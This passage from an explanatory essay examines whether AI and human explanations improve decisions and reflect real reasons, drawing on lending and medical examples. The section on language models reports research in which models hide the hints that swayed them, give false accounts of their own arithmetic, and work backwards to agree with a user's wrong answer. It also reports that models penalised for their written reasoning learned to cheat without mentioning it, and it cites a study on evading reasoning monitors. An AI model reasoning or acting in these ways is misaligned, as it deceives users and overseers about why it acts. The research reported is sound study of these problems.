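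People who saw explanations without feedback did clearly worse than whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone (*g* = −0.31, plausible range −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but it came from only 24 of the 370 results and its plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. Among people who saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

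Feedback could make explanations more useful. Suppose a loan officer repeatedly learns that the model was wrong about applicants whose charts listed a short credit history at the top. She could start to treat such charts as a warning. Without feedback, she might see hundreds of them without noticing the pattern.

However, this comparison is only correlational. None of the 74 papers described an experiment that varied whether people got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as the choice of task. Berger and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics in Vaccaro's analysis, and the direction of the effects didn't change, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences between the studies.

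A positive *g* also does not mean that the explanations caused the success. Bansal's workers learned the right answer after each review. Working with the system, they did better than either people or the system alone, but they did just as well whether or not they saw explanations. So although feedback may be necessary for some explanations to help, it evidently isn't enough.

### Explanations written by language models

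Most of the experiments in these analyses predate chatbots that can write a fluent argument for any answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested arguments of this kind as explanations in three small experiments with science and engineering students.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. For some puzzles the explanation was written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for others it was a heatmap from a different model.

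| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Added confidence without added accuracy is worrying in a hospital, where a doctor who feels sure may not ask for a second opinion.

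In the second experiment, 100 other students each attempted ten hard puzzles. They got 25 per cent right alone and between 54 and 61 per cent right with AI help, with no significant differences between the kinds of help. Students who read the language model's explanations corrected only 16 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 38 per cent for those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. With 20 students in each group, even a gap this large could be due to chance.

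Explanations did much better on the LSAT. Eighty students answered ten difficult questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right about six of them:

| What students saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
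| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the model's accuracy of 60 per cent. They also corrected more of the model's mistakes, so the explanations did more than persuade them to accept its answers. One plausible reason is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both arguments in words, so a reader can compare them line by line, whereas with a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the written explanation back into shapes.

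The two tasks also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were, so Cohen and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered. Each group again had only 20 students. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so we don't know how much the AI's answers alone helped.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants could hardly check. The participants, who had finished high school, judged AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw only the answers, while others also saw one of four additions: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments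 for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures only partly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest when people saw answers without explanations. People shown one-sided arguments accepted more wrong answers than people shown no explanation, but the difference was 4 percentage points. People shown reasoning traces accepted as many wrong answers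 as people shown no explanation, and many more right ones.

People did best when shown arguments for and against an answer, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This fits Miller's proposal that systems should present evidence on both sides. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The benefit may also depend on what people already know. Among those who thought they could solve a problem given time, accuracy was 47 per cent with bare answers and 64 per cent with arguments on both sides. Among those who said they already knew the solution, it was 80 per cent with bare answers and 62 per cent with both sides, though there were few such responses.

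People's opinions were a poor guide to which explanations worked. In 83 per cent of cases, they rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other explanation, even though a different model had written that argument after the AI answered.

### Random highlighting

Sometimes an explanation seems to help for reasons unrelated to its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which some people saw words highlighted by LIME and others saw words highlighted at random. LIME's highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (plausible range 7 to 13), and random highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The ranges overlap, so LIME's real advantage over random highlights could be very small.

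Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. They probably made the system seem more credible, so people followed it more often, which improved their accuracy because the system was much better at the task than they were. Without the random highlights for comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 10 points to what LIME revealed about the model.

Medical researchers could use similar controls. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers shuffled the explanations of insulin doses, without the clinicians' knowledge, so that the stated contributions no longer matched the right features. They did this in only 10 cases, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

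Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Bansal's beer and book reviews, where explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. People could already judge most of these reviews by reading them, and the explanations added almost no useful information to their own judgements. The researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by first testing people without explanations. On the fake hotel reviews, people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the available value, which left much more room for help.

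### Checking, feedback and room to improve

Explanations seem most likely to improve decisions when people can check them, learn how their cases turned out, and have room to improve. Checking has the best experimental support because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard it was, though only with mazes. The LSAT results also support it. The evidence for feedback is weaker because nobody has randomly assigned it. Room to improve is necessary almost by definition, but it is not enough, since clinicians who saw biased advice had a lot to gain by rejecting it and mostly failed to.

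The first two conditions are hard for loan officers to meet. An officer can check whether a listed debt exists, but she may wait years to learn whether the applicant defaults. A doctor usually gets biopsy results within days, but only for the patients she decides to test.

A bank could partly make up for this by training officers on old applications and telling them the outcome after each one. If it randomly chose which officers saw explanations, it could compare how many of the model's mistakes each group corrected. The old files would contain outcomes only for people who got loans, so the bank would learn least about the applicants it tends to refuse.

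## Do stated reasons report the real ones?

Loan officers who follow or overrule a model often have to record why. If an officer writes "short credit history", the bank will normally assume this was her motivating reason. But it could be a rationalisation, even if she sincerely believes it. The same doubt arises when a language model writes out reasons for its answer. Psychologists have studied the problem in people for much longer, mostly by setting up choices with an influence that the researchers know about but the person choosing has not noticed.

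### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

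In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. These reports were unreliable. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number actually influenced.

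Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a much older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he questioned them. Before swinging the cord, Maier had given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. They all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

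Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, not whether they knew the process itself. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed better. This is a fair point about introspection, but it doesn't help a loan applicant much. If an officer is harsher on the last file of the day, an accurate account of her deliberations still leaves out part of the reason she refused the loan.

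People can also give reasons for a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent including those reported afterwards.

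Some participants then praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These reasons can't have influenced the choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so the explanations sometimes still reflected the real choice. Independent raters compared the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs and found no difference in how detailed, confident or emotional they were.

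Few people have much at stake in choosing between two photographs, but Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results by secretly switching samples of jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions, and notes that earlier experiments found the effect even after allowing for how attentive and engaged people were.

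More recent evidence suggests that people know their own reasons better than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as home size or plot quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match.

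About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. Observers who had watched all of a participant's choices estimated that participant's weights less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

These results don't really conflict with the older ones. Morris and colleagues asked participants about attributes they had seen listed on every trial, whereas few shoppers would think of position as an attribute of stockings. A loan officer can probably say fairly accurately how she weighed income against missed payments. She is much less likely to know whether an applicant's name affected her, and if she did know, she would have a reason to hide it.

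### What rationalisation is good for

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people rationalise because it is useful on the whole. In his example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because heights are dangerous, it has a false account of its action but a true belief about heights. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". Instincts, habits and social norms often guide us well, and we can learn from them by inventing reasons for what they make us do.

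An experienced officer may feel uneasy about an application before she knows why. While looking for a reason, she might notice that the stated income is too high for the job. That is useful to know even if it did not cause her unease. But her unease could also come from prejudice, and rationalising would then turn the prejudice into a belief about credit risk. Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes does harm and claims only that it is beneficial on average. Even when it helps the officer, it may not help the applicant, who would be disputing a stated reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

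Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, reply that rationalization may help by making people more predictable, not by giving them truer beliefs. If so, an invented reason could still be useful to later applicants, because an officer who has blamed one refusal on a short credit history may feel bound to treat the next applicant with a short history the same way.

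Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments. We reach most conclusions by intuition. When we then reason about them, we tend to look for support instead of mistakes. They think this is why people do badly on many reasoning problems when they work alone but much better when they argue with someone who has an interest in finding the flaws. An officer's written reasons are therefore a weaker safeguard if no colleague challenges them.

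They also think people who expect to defend a decision favour one that is easy to justify, which may not be the best. This complicates the claim that having to give reasons makes people decide more carefully. In a bank, the easiest decision to justify is often the one the model recommended. A rule that officers must explain every departure from the model could discourage them from overruling it even when they should.

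### Reading an explanation with an opinion already formed

A loan officer who reads an explanation of a score already has views about what makes someone a good borrower. Selbst and Barocas think people usually rely on intuition to judge a model's rule once they have learned it. They warn that intuition can make us reject a valid rule because it is unfamiliar, or accept a false one because it fits what we already believe.

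Selbst and Barocas use the example of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. The mistake is easy to understand because wolves live in snowy places. But while writing about it, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been in the snow, and had to look it up. An explanation with the huskies in the snow would apparently have been just as convincing. Other patterns have no obvious explanation. If a model rated pneumonia patients as low-risk because they had skin cancer, even a doctor might not know whether to believe it. Intuition is least helpful with surprising patterns like this, and finding them is a large part of what machine learning is for.

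For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they used AI advice. Half used facts such as age, job and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. The others guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's answers, ten of which were right. Eight of the cases also came with LIME's weights or highlighting, while each of the other eight came with two similar past cases, showing the AI's answers and the correct ones.

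| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with the AI and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with the AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Participants sometimes overruled the AI because they had a strong opinion about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot, or because they disagreed with the weight the explanation gave to a feature. They also overruled it when they saw signs that it was unreliable, especially if it had been wrong about both similar cases.

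LIME seems to have interfered with people's own opinions, partly because the highlighting drew their attention before they had read the biography. One participant complained that it made them "think less". When the AI was wrong but participants had been right working alone, they gave the right answer again in 24 of 38 cases with similar examples, but in only 13 of 31 with LIME.

In 8 of the 18 failures with LIME, participants said they had no strong opinion and deferred to the AI. In four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. In the remaining six, they found the explanation agreeable, although it supported an answer they had earlier been right to reject. One person saw medical words highlighted next to the answer "professor" and decided that this could be a professor of medicine, so the words no longer counted as evidence against the AI. The numbers are small, and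 most participants had experience with machine learning, so Chen and colleagues treat the comparisons as exploratory.

An officer can use her intuition to check the model if she decides beforehand that missed payments should matter and the applicant's postcode should not, then looks at whether the chart matches. If she opens the chart first and is reassured by a familiar factor near the top, she may only be using it to confirm her intuition, and she should ask whether any chart the model was likely to produce would have worried her.

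Checking an explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. Participants who saw LIME switched to a wrong answer in 6 of the 95 cases where they and the AI had both been right, mainly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of a feature. An officer would make the same mistake by rejecting a sound score because one bar on a chart looks too long.

### What language models leave out

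Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, but these explanations can leave out what influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding misleading cues to questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was A, which made the models more likely to choose A for the new question. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue. The rest gave other reasons, as the shoppers did with the stockings.

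Those models are long out of date, and later ones write out much more reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

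An account can also be false rather than incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. It presumably learned to describe addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

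Another of their examples is closer to rationalisation. A user asked the model to check his calculation of 5 times the cosine of a large number, and said that he had got 4. The model could not work out the cosine but wrote that it was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The researchers looked inside the network and found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8. The written steps looked like a check but were very unlikely to reveal an error in his answer.

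Developers can make this worse by penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned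 to cheat without writing about them.

Models do sometimes describe themselves accurately. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) discusses an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then report which tendency they had acquired, although nothing in the training examples described it. *Self-Interpretability* goes further by training models to give randomly chosen weights to the attributes of options such as flats and loans. The models could report these weights with some accuracy, as people could in the study by Morris and his co-authors. It is less clear that the models were observing their own computation. The training that made Betley's models take risks may also have taught them to describe themselves as risk-takers.

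### Problems too hard to solve without writing

Some researchers reply that most of these experiments used problems a model could answer without writing anything down. Many people can add 36 and 59 in their heads and give any explanation they like, but they need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and what they write is part of how they get the answer.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave models harmful tasks too difficult to do without written steps, while a second model read the reasoning to catch them. The models had trouble hiding what they were doing unless they got a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, varied the hint experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*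 (2025) by making some hints hard to use. When a model could use a hint only by reasoning about it in writing, it nearly always mentioned the hint.

The Anthropic study of hints seems to contradict this, because the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. But the hints were easy to use even on hard questions, since a model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any steps. Whether a model states its real reason seems to depend on how hard that reason is to use, not on how hard the question is.

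Many of the influences that worry people about lending can affect a language model's decision without any written reasoning. The model might need several steps of arithmetic to decide whether an applicant could afford the repayments, and if so, its written working is probably informative. But it could react to a foreign-sounding name on the form without writing any steps, so the name's absence from its reasoning is poor evidence that the name made no difference.

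The bank may not see the full reasoning anyway. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of it. Even if the name came up in the reasoning, the summary could leave it out.

### Telling an explanation from a rationalisation

Even a careful reader can't tell from a stated reason alone whether it was the real one. The raters who compared people's explanations of swapped and unswapped photographs found them equally confident and detailed. An appeals court can avoid the problem by reviewing only whether the reasons are good, but a bank that wants to know why its officers or its model refuse applicants has to test the reasons they give.

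A bank can start by changing the stated reason. If an explanation attributes an applicant's high risk score to her short credit history, staff can enter a longer history, leave everything else alone and run the credit model again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation was wrong. Staff should also change things the explanation did not mention. Turpin and his co-authors showed this way that their cues influenced the models they tested, and a bank could do the same by changing the names on applications that a language model assesses.

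Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks the answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that it had not depended on the reasoning.

A decision may have more than one sufficient reason. If the bank would refuse anyone with a short history or high debts, and an applicant has both, removing only one from the file would not change the result. Both reasons are real, but staff would discover this only by removing them together.

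The officer is harder to test this way because she can't forget a file and assess it afresh. The bank could give the same file to many officers and randomly change one detail in half the copies. This would show whether that detail influences officers in general, but not whether it influenced her in this case. Similarly, the stocking experiment shows that position affected the shoppers as a group, but not which of them would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order.

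Her other decisions provide more personal evidence, because a real reason should also predict what she does in similar cases. Suppose she says that she refuses people mainly because of short credit histories, and her last 80 decisions look like this:

| Applicants | Short history: refused | Long history: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Everyone else | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

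She refused 23 of the 40 applicants with short histories and 18 of the 40 with long ones, so her stated reason predicts her decisions poorly. She refused 32 of the 40 immigrants and only 9 of the 40 other applicants. The immigrants' files may differ in some other way that explains the gap, so the record does not prove prejudice, but it is a good reason to doubt her account.

Models are easier to test because the bank can invent as many new cases as it likes. It could ask a language model which changes to an application would reverse its recommendation, then make those changes and check. Even if the predictions are accurate, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS predicted its scores, but according to Rudin, the approximation may have relied on race when COMPAS did not. The bank should therefore also remove the factor a reason cites and see whether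 the recommendation changes.

The bank should also ask whether the model could have given reasons against the decision. In the photograph experiment, participants would apparently have defended whichever face they were handed, so their reasons were little evidence of why they had chosen one. Similarly, a language model told to defend a refusal will do so even when the applicant should have got the loan. The bank can check by asking it to defend an approval of the same application. If both arguments are equally persuasive, neither is much help to the officer in deciding what to do.

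Babic and colleagues object that LIME builds a simple model that would also have refused the applicant, so its explanation always agrees with the decision. But the explanation can still show that the decision had a bad basis, as it did with the snow. If LIME's weights match the bank's model, an officer can therefore learn something from LIME that she could not learn from an argument written to defend the refusal.

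The officer could give a provisional decision and her reasons before she sees the model's score, so that she can't adopt the model's conclusion and then defend it. She could also record what would change her mind, such as seeing a self-employed applicant's missing accounts. Suppose he sends them and they are in order. If she refuses him again for a reason that was already in the file, the missing accounts were probably not why she refused him the first time.

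## Does an explanation show a cause or a correlation?

An explanation such as "her short credit history raised her risk" can be true of a model's score but false as a claim about what causes defaults. Suppose a bank tests it by entering a longer credit history, and the applicant's risk score falls. The test shows that her short history raised the score, but not whether a short history makes people default. The model would give it the same weight if it only tended to occur with something that does, such as unsteady work.

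A loan officer who only wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay can use a correlation, as long as it continues to hold. The difference between a correlation and a cause matters once someone acts on the explanation, for example by changing a patient's treatment or telling an applicant to clear a debt.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

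The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors also thought that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

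Suppose 100 asthmatics go to intensive care and 5 die, but 20 would have died at home. Suppose also that 100 other patients get ordinary hospital care and 10 die, but 12 would have died at home.

| | Died with usual care | Would have died at home | Extra deaths at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 asthmatics | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 100 other patients | 10 | 12 | 2 |

A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a risk of 5 per cent for asthmatics and 10 per cent for everyone else. Both predictions are right and will stay right for new patients who get the same care. But if the hospital needs to free 100 beds and sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it will send home the asthmatics, and 15 more people will die. If it sent home 100 of the other patients instead, two more people would die. To make this decision, the hospital needs the last column of the table. The model can't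 learn it from the records, because none of these patients stayed at home.

A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered a patient's risk score. That is true of the model, and in one sense of the world, because asthma got patients into intensive care, which saved them. But asthma no longer lowers the risk when the hospital uses the score to decide who gets that care.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also done well because of more aggressive treatment, a network could have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

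Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It predicted deaths slightly better than the opaque models they compared it with, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same reason.

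They suggest repairing such a model by deleting asthma's contribution or redrawing it by hand. In the invented example, deleting it would make the model predict a risk of about 10 per cent for asthmatics, the same as for other patients and half the 20 per cent they would face at home. So a readable model makes the mistake easier to find, but the correct number has to come from another source.

### Observing and intervening

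The mistake comes from confusing what we see when people are in a certain situation with what would happen if we put them in it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps these apart. In the example:

- P(death | asthma) = 0.05 is the share of asthmatics in the records who died. The vertical bar means "given".
- P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 0.20 is the share who would die if the hospital sent them all home.

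Including some asthmatics who stayed at home in the records would not necessarily solve the problem. Doctors would probably have sent home only the mildest cases, so the observed death rate, P(death | asthma, home), could be far below 0.20.

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives a simpler example. Studying longer raises a student's grade, so a teacher can estimate from the grades how long each student studied. But adding points to a student's grade would not change how long that student had studied. A feature attribution for the teacher's estimate would correctly rank the grade as the most important input, even though grades do not cause studying.

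### Weight on an unrelated feature

An explanation can even highlight a feature that does not correlate with the outcome. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model has to adjust a patient's reading for her age.

To see how this works, let *s* be the number of points that the disease adds to a patient's reading, and *d* the number that her age adds. The model has two inputs. One is her reading, measured as points above that of a healthy young adult, so *x*₁ = *s* + *d*. The other is the normal increase for her age, so *x*₂ = *d*. Suppose the disease adds 20 points and old age adds 30, and that half the patients in each age group are ill:

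| Patient | *s* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, ill | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Younger, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older, ill | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Older, healthy | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The reading alone is misleading, because the healthy older patient has a higher reading than the ill younger patient. Age alone doesn't help predict illness. But subtracting age from the reading gives *x*₁ − *x*₂ = (*s* + *d*) − *d* = *s*, which identifies the ill patients perfectly. The best model therefore gives age a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight on the reading. A feature like *x*₂ is called a suppressor. It contains no information about the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

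*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to the suppressor in such models. For the older patient who is ill, SHAP in its usual form would give +25 for her reading and −15 for her age. A doctor might wrongly conclude that old age protects people from the disease.

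SHAP describes the model accurately here. Entering a lower age for this patient without changing her reading would raise her score. A deletion test would also confirm that age matters, since the model does much worse without it. But as this patient actually got older, her reading and the allowance for her age would rise together, and her score would stay the same.

A method called Pattern avoids the problem by measuring how each feature varies with the model's output across all the patients. In the table, the average output is 10 for both younger and older patients, so Pattern gives age no importance. Haufe and his co-authors think methods should behave this way. They propose that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

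That rule suits a doctor looking for signs of disease. It would be less helpful to a developer who needs to know which inputs must be accurate, because the model makes mistakes if the hospital records ages wrongly. An auditor who sees that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex can't tell from the weight whether the model is treating sex as a sign of ability or correcting for a test that underrates women. To find out, she has to learn how sex, the test and job performance are related.

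Readable models also have this problem, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is about as readable as a model can be. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate. They also think suppressors are common in real data, but the proofs concern a linear model with two features. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. It is unclear how often suppressors distort explanations of, say, credit scores.

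### When a causal reading is allowed

Under some conditions, a predictive model can reveal causes. Zhao and Hastie show this for the partial dependence plot, a common way to graph how a model responds to one feature. To draw one for income, a bank sets every applicant's income in its data to €20,000, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model on all the applicants and averages the scores. It then repeats this for other incomes.

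Let *X* be the feature of interest, *C* all the other features and *f* the model. The height of the plot at *x* is the average of *f*(*x*, *C*) over everyone in the data. Zhao and Hastie noticed that Pearl had used the same calculation to work out the effect of an intervention on an outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)] = the average of E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *C*] over everyone in the data

E stands for the expected value. A good predictive model estimates E[*Y* | *X*, *C*], so the two formulas can give the same answer.

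Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital has 100 pneumonia patients, half of them severely ill, and doctors send most of the severe cases to intensive care:

| | Died in intensive care | Died on an ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All | 11 of 50 (22%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

In the bottom row, intensive care looks slightly harmful. A partial dependence plot instead compares the model's average predicted risk if all 100 patients were in intensive care with the average if all 100 were on an ordinary ward. The average is 17.5 per cent in intensive care, halfway between 25 and 10 per cent, and 30 per cent on an ordinary ward. If severity is the only thing that affected both where patients went and whether they died, intensive care does cut the risk of death by 12.5 percentage points.

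Zhao and Hastie say that a causal reading requires a model that predicts well and enough knowledge of the subject to draw a diagram of what causes what. The diagram has to satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- **The other features must account for every common cause of *X* and the outcome.** If doctors also kept frail-looking patients out of intensive care, and nobody recorded frailty, the plot would make intensive care look better than it is.
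- **None of the other features may be an effect of *X*.** Suppose the records include blood oxygen after a day of treatment, and intensive care saves patients by raising it. The plot holds oxygen constant, so it would hide the benefit.

The blood pressure example fails the second part. A partial dependence plot for age would slope downwards, even though age has no effect on the disease, because the plot holds the patient's reading constant and age affects that reading. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes causal versions of these plots, which adjust only for a suitable set of variables.

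When the conditions hold, the result can be quite different from the raw correlation. In data on 506 areas around Boston, house prices tend to rise with distance from the main centres of employment. After adjusting for features such as crime and pollution, Zhao and Hastie found that greater distance instead lowered prices, though mostly for houses very close to the centres. They admit that the causal assumptions in their examples are their own subjective judgements. The result can also depend on the choice of model. When they plotted the effect of a car's acceleration on its fuel economy, three algorithms produced different trends.

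A bank can seldom be this confident about its own causal diagram. Income, debt, credit history and type of work all affect one another, and lenders collect data to predict defaults, not to rule out common causes. A partial dependence plot of a credit model therefore usually describes only how the model behaves, not what causes defaults.

### Advice that works on paper

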